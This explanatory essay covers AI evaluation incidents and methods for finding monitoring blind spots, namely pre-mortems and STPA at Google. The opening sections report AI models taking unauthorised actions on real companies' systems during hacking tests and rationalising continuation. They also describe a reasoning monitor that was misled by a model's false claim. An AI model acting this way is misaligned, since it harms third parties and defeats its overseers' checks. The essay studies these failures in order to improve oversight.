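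A connection test doesn't help when the model is meant to have internet access. The police tip came from a task on live webpages, so the access was presumably deliberate. In a separate cyber test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in August it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. These tests relied on the assumption that the model would behave acceptably on other people's sites, and someone has to watch its actions to check that.

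### What Anthropic concluded about the models

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test environment. The models had repeatedly described their targets as simulated, and the company thought it arguably reasonable for them to have believed this. In its September assessment Anthropic withdrew that reading, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* came out after the assessment but still gave the July explanation, that the environment had lied by accident "and the model believed it".

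Anthropic now sees two faults in the models as well. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the exercise. It considers the incidents more severe examples of misbehaviour it had already described, not a new kind.

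To test for biased reasoning, researchers showed the results Mythos 5 had received during its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the run had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Part of this gap may be because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, which nobody had asked the model during the run.

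In another experiment, researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Even so, it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as without the added evidence. When a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

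Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. It has since built a replica with these features, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real situations, since the replica is itself a simulation.

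When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 run, because it treated the model's false claim that the environment was simulated as true. Such a monitor needs evidence about the environment from a source other than the model it is checking.

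### The response and its critics

Anthropic now asks everyone who runs such tests to verify that the environment is isolated before each evaluation, monitor runs as they happen, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access", which could turn out to be false. The instruction still applies even if the environment is open.

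After the website cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring works reliably. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case it described (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). That is a reconstruction, and it has the usual weakness that the developers already knew which cases the tools had to catch. Suspending access also makes the evaluations a less realistic picture of how a model will use the live web.

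Rijo also criticises the October report for not giving the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the rate at which the behaviour occurred. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the impact was minimal because the behaviour is rare or because Anthropic was lucky. All the findings come from Anthropic itself, though it has agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

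Outsiders disagreed about what the July disclosure meant. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar drew the same lesson as from OpenAI's case, that containment and long-established security practice decide the outcome. Those measures were the easiest way to prevent the break-ins, but the replays suggest that poor containment was not the only problem. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes one analyst who treated the disclosure as boasting and another who said it was unclear whether models were escaping on their own. Anthropic largely agrees with the second analyst, since it says that its models used an open path. The charge of boasting fits poorly with the September assessment, which made the models look worse than the company had first said.

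### The same failure at other companies

CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed its models entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed the same. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, this has happened at four leading developers, which suggests a shared assumption that tests are isolated from real systems and that a model being tested needs less monitoring than a released product.

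The evidence for this is only suggestive, because similar outcomes can have different causes. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment, while Anthropic's went through a connection that someone had left open. Checking the connection before the test would have caught Anthropic's problem but probably not OpenAI's. The disclosures came close together partly because one company's report prompted another to look, so their timing is weak evidence of when the failures began.

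If developers do share an assumption, comparing one company's practice with its competitors' won't expose it, because they could all have the same gap.

### The question to ask beforehand

In hindsight, it would have been useful to ask what had to be true for the hacking tests to be harmless, and how anyone knew it was true. The tests had to have no internet connection. The evidence for that was the configuration and the partner's understanding of it, and no measurement backed this up. Analysts ask much the same questions in a hazard analysis that looks for faulty feedback.

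Before the incidents, this answer would have been one of many. A team might also have listed the assumptions that the scoring program worked, that the target machine was running, and that no fictional company shared its name with a real one. The last assumption also turned out to matter. Still, a connection is easy to test and the possible harm was serious, so this answer would have belonged near the top of the list. It may have seemed less urgent in February 2025, when Anthropic began running cyber evaluations with a much weaker model, but leaving the assumption unchecked became more dangerous as the models improved.

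A better question for the task that produced the false tip would have been "What is the worst page a model could be given?" Pages chosen at random from the web will eventually include a form that police officers or doctors act on, and a model told to carry out a task on the page may well submit that form.

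## Pre-mortems in experiments and in use

Once a test has done damage, it is easy to ask what had to be true for it to be harmless. A pre-mortem is a way to get a team to ask such questions while the plan can still change. Gary Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) set out the usual procedure in two pages of the Harvard Business Review. Government agencies, engineers and software teams have since adopted the method, but Collins's *The premortem* describes the academic literature on it as "thin".

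### The procedure

The exercise starts once the team knows the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally not mention for fear of being impolite. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep taking turns until all the reasons are recorded. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

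Organisations that use pre-mortems have added their own rules. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) describes the practice at US Department of Energy sites, where EFCOG's members are contractors. Nobody may talk during the writing, which ends after 20 minutes, or sooner if fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. The team can include a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. After the reading, the whole group works out a response to each risk, and members can vote for the three that worry them most. EFCOG advises holding the session early, when people feel less guilty about criticising a colleague's work, but only once they know enough about the project.

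### Why it might work

In an ordinary critique, the leader asks what might go wrong. "Nothing much" is an acceptable answer, particularly from people who have spent months on the plan. A pre-mortem rules out that answer by assuming the plan has failed, and it lets the group discuss what would cause a failure without first settling how likely one is.

Someone who criticises a plan in a normal meeting may look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem the leader has asked for criticism. Klein describes a project to give military planners new algorithms. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention.

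In 2022 Klein demonstrated the problem on a class that had come to learn the method. He let them read the workshop's agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott (2023), who was in the audience, had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away.

It also helps to have people write alone, because quieter people don't have to wait for a confident colleague to finish. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem* cites a meta-analysis in which brainstorming groups produced fewer unique ideas than individuals did.

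In the laptop story, someone in the room already knew about the problem. The same is true of Klein's story about a corporate deadline that nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute meeting. Pre-mortems may therefore be best at bringing out what people know but have not said. If so, a pre-mortem would have helped more with the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which OpenAI's staff had already discussed, than with the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests, which nobody knew about.

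### A customer-service agent

Suppose an online electronics shop is about to launch an AI agent that answers questions, issues refunds and updates account details in 20,000 conversations a day. The planned monitoring suite tracks response times, failed requests to other systems, the share of conversations resolved without a human, and the rating each customer gives when the chat ends. A judge model grades 200 random conversations a day for courtesy and compliance with the shop's policies. Call-centre staff can report problems through an online form.

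To find blind spots, the leader has to describe a failure that the monitoring missed: "It is six months after launch. The agent has seriously harmed customers, and every dashboard stayed normal throughout. What happened?" If the leader said only that the project had failed, many of the reasons would concern late delivery, high costs or customers who disliked the agent, and managers would notice most of those without help.

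Before the session, someone saves a copy of the planned suite. Afterwards, the team asks, for each reason, which reading would have changed, whether the change would have been large enough to notice, and who would have acted on it. Five answers might look like this.

| What a team member wrote | What the planned suite would show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system accepted refund requests but never paid, and the agent told customers the money was on its way | No failed requests, a resolved conversation and a good rating, because customers rate the chat before they miss the money | Misleading metric |
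| A stranger talked the agent into changing the email address on someone else's account | A polite, resolved conversation; no metric covers whether the person owned the account | Missing metric |
| In 1 conversation in 100,000, the agent told a customer to keep using a damaged battery | Usually nothing, because the daily sample is too small | Weak signal |
| Call-centre staff reported strange cases, but nobody had the job of reading the form | A growing pile of reports | Ignored signal |
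| An update made the agent freeze in the middle of conversations | Slow responses, which set off an alarm | Already covered |

The battery case shows why the team should do the arithmetic. Over six months, the agent would give the dangerous advice about 36 times. The judge would read about 36,400 conversations in that time, so it would have roughly a 30% chance of reading at least one of the 36. A team that only asked whether anyone reviews the conversations would have marked this reason as covered.

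The other verdicts are still opinions, but the team can test some of them. For the refund case, engineers could make the payment system in a test copy accept requests without paying, run a few hundred simulated chats and watch the dashboards. If no reading changes, they have shown that the blind spot exists. The remedy would be to compare the refunds the agent has promised with the money that has left the shop's account each day. The team should wait until after these checks to vote on which reasons matter most, because a frightening failure that already triggers an alarm needs no more of the team's time.

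The refund case is invented but realistic. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of incidents in a live system of AI agents. It reports that thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from happening again. The longest-lasting failures arose in the connections between simple parts that each worked correctly. The best detector was a person reading the system's output, and the shop's planned suite doesn't include one.

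### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein cites one paper in support of the method, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He credits them with finding that prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened, improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

Collins finds that Klein's sentence overstates the paper's result. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the result does not support Klein's use of the word "correctly".

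The figure changed again when EFCOG attached Klein's article to its guidance and told its members that studies had shown an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. Going by the 1989 result, a team that would normally list ten reasons might list thirteen. The longer list doesn't show whether any of the extra three could really happen, which is what matters to someone looking for blind spots.

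It is also unclear how much imagining a future date contributes. In the comparison, as Collins describes it, one group looks back on a certain event and the other looks ahead to a possible one, so the groups differ in both certainty and time. Collins credits the certainty and gives no separate result for the change in time. If the benefit comes from certainty, the leader of the electronics shop's session could leave out "six months after launch" and lose little, as long as everyone accepts that the harm happened.

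### Lower confidence

Several experiments have measured how confident people are in a plan before and after a pre-mortem. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The five conditions included a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The researchers attributed this to students assuming that failure was certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

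Keysor and colleagues found a similar effect when 53 students considered a plan for responding to a security breach at their university. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or with group discussion, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. A sample of that size would miss a moderate difference more often than not, so the result is weak evidence that groups and individuals do equally well.

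In 2004 two psychologists reported that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and did not find the effect. The students considered a failure that might happen rather than assuming one that had, as in a pre-mortem, so the result is weak evidence about pre-mortems themselves.

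On balance, the evidence that pre-mortems lower confidence is fairly good. How useful that is depends on whether the team was overconfident, and even then, a general loss of confidence doesn't show which metric to fix. The effect may also be temporary. When the students in the H1N1 study went on to propose solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem. That is reasonable if the solutions were good, but the electronics shop's team could also write a remedy beside every reason for failure and leave reassured without having changed the suite.

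### Blaming causes outside the team

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of experiments, which found a side effect. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an unspecified one, or did nothing.

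The pre-mortem lowered confidence here too, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failing were more likely to blame things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to try to improve their results, such as by doing research or revising their prediction.

If a team chose its own metrics, this tendency could hide the fault it is looking for. The electronics shop's staff might write that fraudsters attacked the agent, that customers misunderstood it, or that the supplier changed the model without notice. All of these could happen, but a team that listed only these might improve its fraud controls or seek a stricter supplier contract without having to ask whether the resolution rate it picked means anything.

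The narrower prompt should counteract some of this blame-shifting, because the team also has to explain why the dashboards stayed normal. If someone blames fraudsters, the leader can ask why no reading changed when the fraud began. The answer will concern the suite, whatever the original cause was. No experiment has tested this prompt. The participants in the four studies were individuals predicting their own results, often in sports where luck matters, so we don't know whether a team of engineers would shift the blame as much.

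### Longer lists

Like the 1989 paper, a master's thesis counted the reasons people gave. Its two experiments compared the pre-mortem with an exercise in which people imagine the worst case. In one, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, and the number of reasons did not differ significantly between the methods. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both, the two methods led people to different types of reason, so a team with time for both might get more from them than from a longer session of either one.

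The best records of pre-mortems in practice come from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear site in South Carolina. EFCOG analysed 39 pre-mortems there, which took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of 425 risks that entered projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems. The other 26% came from later reviews that went through each project activity by activity.

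The 74% overstates the pre-mortem's advantage because the pre-mortem always came first, so it got credit for every obvious risk that the later review would also have found. The risks found later were, on the whole, about as serious as those from the pre-mortems. A developer who stopped after the pre-mortem could therefore expect to miss some major risks that a more systematic search would find. EFCOG counted the risks people named rather than those that came true, and neither percentage includes the risks that both methods missed.

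Long lists of possible failures don't necessarily change plans. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams at the start of a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet few teams simplified their games. This result and the lack of extra action in the studies by Gandhi and her colleagues suggest that the session should end with someone assigned to change the suite by a set date.

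### Real failures

Only one of these experiments compared people's lists with a real failure. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, tested pre-mortems against ordinary brainstorming. A "black swan" is a risk that is hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

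The scenario came from a historical project that had missed some serious risks. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility and noted which ones matched those the real project had missed. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored well on both scales and were better at identifying the ones the real project had missed.

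This is much better evidence than a count of reasons. The failures were real, and random assignment made teams using either method equally likely to include someone who knew the history. But 101 people in teams of that size make at most 25 teams, or about a dozen for each method, and all of them worked on the same torpedo. The experiment also compared pre-mortems only with brainstorming, a fairly weak alternative, so it doesn't show whether a pre-mortem would find anything that a hazard analysis or a coverage audit would miss.

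The same master's thesis describes an experiment that measured results instead of predictions. Working in teams, 52 Army cadets completed six timed field exercises that required planning. They used a pre-mortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach. They took no longer to plan and carry out the exercises.

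The cadets' lower number of fouls is the best sign that a pre-mortem can improve what people do. It doesn't show that the cadets had foreseen the mistakes they avoided, since the pre-mortem might just have made them more careful. Field exercises also give quick feedback, so a team that overlooks something soon finds out. A team with a blind spot in its monitoring suite gets no such feedback, and being more careful in general may not help it much.

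Records from ordinary use could fill some of this gap if teams kept their pre-mortem lists and later compared them with what happened. But some teams have reasons not to keep them. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems in the US government, warn that the results could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy, and that participants could use the exercise to water down a plan. They held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An AI company worried about lawsuits might do the same, but then it could not show that anyone had predicted a failure or learn which staff tend to be right.

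### Pre-mortems for AI systems

No study from 2025 or 2026 has measured how many real failures a pre-mortem finds in an AI system. The closest work either counts the risks people list or tests whether language models benefit from thinking ahead.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports that teams with an AI assistant listed 48% more possible impacts on people for a chatbot companion and 22% more for a medical AI. The risks people raised were more often about whole systems and long-term effects, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. Developers already test models' capabilities heavily, so people may be the better source for failures such as a report form that nobody reads. It would make sense for people to write their own lists before seeing the AI's.

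Researchers have also tried replacing the people with AI agents. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) has groups of agents brainstorm the risks of chatbot companions, and uses as a benchmark 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners came up with in eight workshops. Agents would get credit for matching the practitioners' worries, including any that never come true, but not for finding a real failure that all 45 had overlooked.

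A pre-mortem prompt has not made language models noticeably better at forecasting. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions about future events. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. The pre-mortem prompt lowered the score by 0.008 compared with a plain question, a difference that was not statistically significant. All four models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Forecasting is also quite different from finding blind spots, because a forecaster only has to say how likely an event is, not how it would happen.

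*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason to be careful about asking a model how it will go wrong. It asked models which questions their forecasts would depend on. It then had them make many forecasts of the same event and extracted the factual questions on which those forecasts disagreed.

They grouped questions with the same meaning and counted the groups that contained both predicted and actual questions. For 59 college basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained both, compared with 39.2% when the researchers randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels. Before one game, a model's predicted question was whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed on how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. The models were mostly small, and a disagreement between forecasts is not a failure. Still,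 the result suggests that a model can give sensible-sounding reasons in advance that have little to do with what later influences it. If the electronics shop asked its agent to take part in the pre-mortem, the agent's answers would need the same checks as everyone else's.

Looking ahead for failures seems to help models with their own plans when the instructions are specific. *SIMMER* (2026) tests a prompt that has a model run through structured checks for possible failures before it writes a plan. On 100 simulated tasks, GPT-5.4's plans contained on average 1.48 fewer failures with the prompt than without it. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan, from 0.55. These figures count failures in the plans, not concerns the model raised, but they come from a simulator, and the prompt is closer to a checklist than to a pre-mortem. Specific guidance might matter because, without it, an agent's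 criticism of its own plan can become "unreliable or overly speculative" (*PreFlect*, 2026). *PreFlect* therefore gives the agent patterns of error taken from its earlier attempts. A human team could similarly read a few incident reports from comparable products before it starts writing, though it might then think only of failures like those.

A proper test of pre-mortems on AI systems would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take designs for several AI products, each with a known failure and a monitoring suite that missed it, and ask some teams to do a pre-mortem and others an ordinary review. They would count how many teams in each group named the failure and how many other proposed reasons for failure a developer would have had to check before reaching it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) already uses part of this design in a survey of individuals. Its 24 scenarios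 represent 12 known failure modes, and some participants read how someone uses the AI, but not the failure, before describing what could go wrong.

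## STPA at Google

A pre-mortem depends on somebody in the room thinking of the failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) relies less on imagination. Analysts draw how the parts of a system command and inform one another, then ask the same questions about every command. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) laid the theoretical groundwork in the early 2000s, and she and John Thomas, also of MIT, wrote the standard guide, the *STPA Handbook*, in 2018. Safety engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine have used STPA for more than ten years. Google first tried it in 2020, according to Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*. (This is Theo Klein, a Google engineer, not the Gary Klein who wrote about pre-mortems.)

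The Google systems are mostly ordinary software, not AI models, but one case shows how a failure can build up for weeks while every monitor shows normal readings. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) describe the case in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX. Both work at Google and promote STPA there. Falzone leads STPA sessions, and Treynor Sloss founded the company's site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running.

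### The quota outage

Many of Google's internal services have a quota that limits how much computing capacity they may use. A program called the quota rightsizer tracks how much each service uses. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the program lowers the quota so that the capacity doesn't sit idle.

In 2021 the rightsizer received data that far understated a critical service's usage, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks before a new quota took effect, so that someone could step in if it was wrong. But the system did not notify anyone of the pending cut, and nobody stepped in. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

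### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps. In the first, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Google's training material gives lost revenue, lost trust, breaches of the law and injury as examples. The analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the rightsizer, one hazard would be that a service has, or is about to have, less capacity than it needs. This might do no harm on a quiet night, but on a busy day users would get errors.

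In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. Each box is a controller, which gives commands, or a process that a controller acts on, and many boxes are both. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) adds two things inside each controller: a process model, which is its current picture of the process below it, and a way of choosing commands based on that picture. The rightsizer's picture of a service is largely a usage figure. The rightsizer sits above the system that enforces quotas and below the engineers, who can change the rightsizer's settings or stop a cut.

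Thomas also lists four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. During the weeks of delay, Google's engineers presumably met the first three. They wanted the service to have enough capacity, they could have stopped the cut, and they understood what a low quota does. They did not meet the fourth, because they could not see that a cut was coming.

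### Unsafe commands and where they come from

The third step is to identify when each command would be unsafe. STPA has four types of unsafe control action. The second row of the table is Google's own example, and the other rows show how the remaining types could apply to the same command.

| Type of unsafe control action | How it could apply to "reduce the quota" |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The rightsizer leaves a large quota with an idle service, and a busy one can't get capacity |
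| The command is wrong | The rightsizer cuts a quota below what the service needs |
| The command comes at the wrong time | A cut takes effect weeks after the calculation, when the service has grown |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The rightsizer keeps lowering a quota step by step after usage has stopped falling |

The third row is a side effect of Google's precaution, a delay that gives people time to object but also means that the system acts on old data. An analyst who left the delay out of the analysis because they considered it a safeguard would miss this side effect.

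Each unsafe control action also yields a requirement. In this case, the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs. Falzone and Treynor Sloss consider such requirements useful for design and testing, but they mainly want to know how the system could end up violating them.

That is the job of the fourth step, in which the analysts write loss scenarios. There are four places to look:

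- **The controller.** The usage figure is correct, but the rightsizer still cuts too far, perhaps because it averages over a month and ignores the daily peak.
- **The feedback.** The usage figure is too low, and the rightsizer does exactly what its designers intended with a wrong number.
- **The path of the command.** An engineer cancels a cut, but the cancellation never reaches the quota system.
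- **The controlled process.** The quota system receives the right command and carries it out wrongly, for example by applying it to another service.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) says he formalized this step partly because beginners got stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The four sources cover every possibility in a single loop. If the controller gave an unsafe command, its feedback was either right or wrong. If it gave a safe command and the result was still unsafe, the command either failed to arrive properly or arrived and had the wrong effect. Analysts still have to think of the specific causes within each source.

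When Google's analysts looked at the feedback, they found that the usage figure came from a complicated calculation with several data collectors and "some tricky aggregation logic". Google's engineers had worked hard on the algorithm that adjusts quotas, but they understood its input data less well.

### Why every metric could look normal

For example, suppose a service has a quota of 1,500 units of capacity and uses 1,000. One data collector drops out, and the calculated usage falls to 400. The rightsizer adds a 20% margin and schedules a new quota of 480 to take effect in 30 days.

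| Component | What a typical metric would check | Reading during the 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The service | Errors and response times | Normal, because the old quota still applies |
| The usage calculation | Whether a figure arrives on time | Normal |
| The rightsizer | Whether the new quota follows from the usage figure | Normal, since 400 × 1.2 = 480 |
| The quota system | Whether it applies changes on the due date | Normal, since none is due |

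On day 30 the service loses more than half of the capacity it is using, and the first row turns red. Google's usual alarms are based on service level objectives, which are targets such as "99.9% of requests succeed", and they go off when a service is using up its allowance of failures too quickly. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that these targets are normally set for individual components, and that accidents usually develop so suddenly that there is almost no time to react. In this case the alarm would have gone off, but only after the harm had begun.

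A hazard can last much longer than the accident it leads to, and engineers can monitor it directly. In the example, a monitor would compare every pending quota with what the service uses and alert someone if the quota was lower. That person would have had a month to respond.

The monitor needs its own source of data, though. If it took its usage figure from the same faulty calculation, it would compare 480 with 400 and find nothing wrong. If it read usage from the machines that run the service, it would compare 480 with 1,000 and raise an alarm. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness, since it relied on the same user approval that had shaped the training. A cruder monitor could flag any cut of more than half without using usage data. It would catch the cut of 68%, but it would also flag every service that had shrunk that much for good reasons, and engineers might stop reading the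 alerts.

Accounts differ on why the engineers didn't know about the pending change. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the system sent nobody any feedback about it. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes an outage that matches theirs in every detail he gives, although he doesn't name the system. He writes that the delay was 30 days and that indicators showed the unsafe action was coming, but no engineer was monitoring them. If he is right, this was an ignored signal, and Google needed to send an existing indicator to someone responsible. If no usable indicator existed, it was a missing metric, and Google had to build an indicator before it could send one to anyone.

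### Treating the monitors as part of the system

STPA treats monitors as feedback within the system, so analysts have to ask how the monitors could be wrong. Most monitoring plans treat them as outside the system they watch. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) uses an exercise in which engineers must decide whether to roll back a faulty software release. The unsafe control action is not rolling it back while it is harming customers.

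The answers in that exercise and in a similar one by Klein and colleagues include all four kinds of blind spot. The metric may be missing because nobody has set up an alert for this type of error. It may be misleading because automated probes that imitate customers' requests report success while the fault affects a path they don't test. The data may arrive late, or the alert may work but go to the wrong group. The engineer on duty may also consider the alert oversensitive and expect it to go off. In one scenario, two teams share the duty and each assumes the other is handling the alert.

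A developer planning an AI product's monitoring suite could ask the same questions about any decision that depends on the suite, such as whether to withdraw a model. The exercises are classroom examples, so they show the kinds of answers the questions prompt but not how often engineers find a real blind spot this way.

### Whether the analysis came before the outage

Falzone and Treynor Sloss present the analysis of the rightsizer first and then the outage. They write that the scenario with the wrong usage figure "quickly jumped out to us". The article gives no date for the analysis, so it doesn't establish that Google predicted the outage, though a reader could easily conclude that.

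The analysis was probably a reconstruction made after the outage. Holthaus writes that Google has used STPA to analyse several outages in which people received wrong feedback or none, and he gives this one as his example. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that they have anticipated problems "just like this one" in many other systems. If they had anticipated this one too, they would hardly have left that out of an article written to recommend STPA. Google was also new to the method in 2021, when it held its first class. If the analysis did come first, the case would show that Google knew about the flaw and still had the outage.

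The case is a reconstruction, so it is open to hindsight bias, and the article doesn't mention how many other scenarios the analysis of the rightsizer produced. Still, hindsight distorts this case less than it would a pre-mortem, because the method requires analysts to ask what happens if the feedback is wrong, whether or not they suspect it. Any competent team that analysed the command to reduce a quota would have reached that question. I am less sure that they would have found the second fault, the missing notice to engineers, because they would have had to include the engineers in the control structure and treat "cancel the cut" as a command that somebody might fail to give. A team that thought of the rightsizer as pure software could have left the engineers out.

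### A flaw found before launch

Google has better evidence from a system that its engineers analysed before writing the code. The system would take lists of closed roads from an outside supplier and mark the closures on Google Maps. After reviewers had approved the design, Theo Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA on it, and they found about three gaps. The developers asked for more sessions. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, he reports seven design flaws in total and about 27 hours of work across five engineers. Those hours include the repairs, which were quick because the team only had to rewrite a document.

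Google has explained one of the flaws in detail. The system would compare each new list with the previous one and act only on the differences. Suppose the first list has closures on I-95 and 14th Street, and the second adds 25th Street. The system tries to add the 25th Street closure to the map, but the request fails. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the system finds no difference and never retries the request. The map keeps sending drivers down a closed road, for instance into a parade.

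The design assumed that the previous list matched the map. The analysts found this flaw by asking how the system could fail to add a closure missing from the map, then checking what information it would use to decide. In the revised design, the system also gets feedback about which closures are actually on the map.

A planned monitor might have recorded the first failed request. Every later comparison would have run without errors, so a dashboard of successful runs would have looked healthy for as long as the road stayed closed. The trouble starts when a request fails, so Klein and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that no component failed. But brief failures like this are common in large systems, and this one became permanent because of the design.

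This is much stronger evidence than the quota outage, because the engineers identified a specific flaw in advance, anyone can check their reasoning, and an ordinary review had let the flaw through. It is less certain what would have happened without STPA. Thomas and colleagues say that the analysis prevented a major outage for all users in a region, but also that finding the flaws without it would have taken weeks or months "in testing or post-launch". Tests might therefore have caught some of the seven flaws before any user noticed.

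We also can't tell how much of the credit belongs to STPA. Five engineers who spent many more hours on the design might have found some of the flaws with any method, or with none. Klein (2025) says in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that STPA caught critical flaws that traditional methods had missed, but the traditional review and the STPA sessions came one after the other and took different amounts of time. Only a comparison that gave each method equal time could separate the effect of STPA from the effect of the extra hours.

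### Google's figures

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has analysed some of its most complex systems and found "hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts". Each analysis took some engineer-weeks. They also say that engineers often understand the feedback path less well than the control path, and that Google has fixed problems with both quick patches and planned engineering. According to Klein and colleagues, Barroso alone has applied STPA and CAST, its sister method for studying past incidents, to dozens of internal systems.

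The finding about feedback is the most useful of these for planning a monitoring suite, and it doesn't depend on the number of scenarios. Holthaus saw the same thing when teaching: new teams frequently discovered missing or inadequate feedback as soon as they drew their control structure. In one structure with only four boxes, the analysts immediately saw that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. Holthaus may be drawing on some of the same analyses as Falzone and Treynor Sloss, so their accounts may not be fully independent.

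The hundreds of scenarios are harder to interpret, since several can describe the same weakness. Some may also describe failures that an existing safeguard prevents, because the list of unsafe control actions ignores safeguards at first. Google has not published how many scenarios its engineers confirmed, fixed, or found to be impossible.

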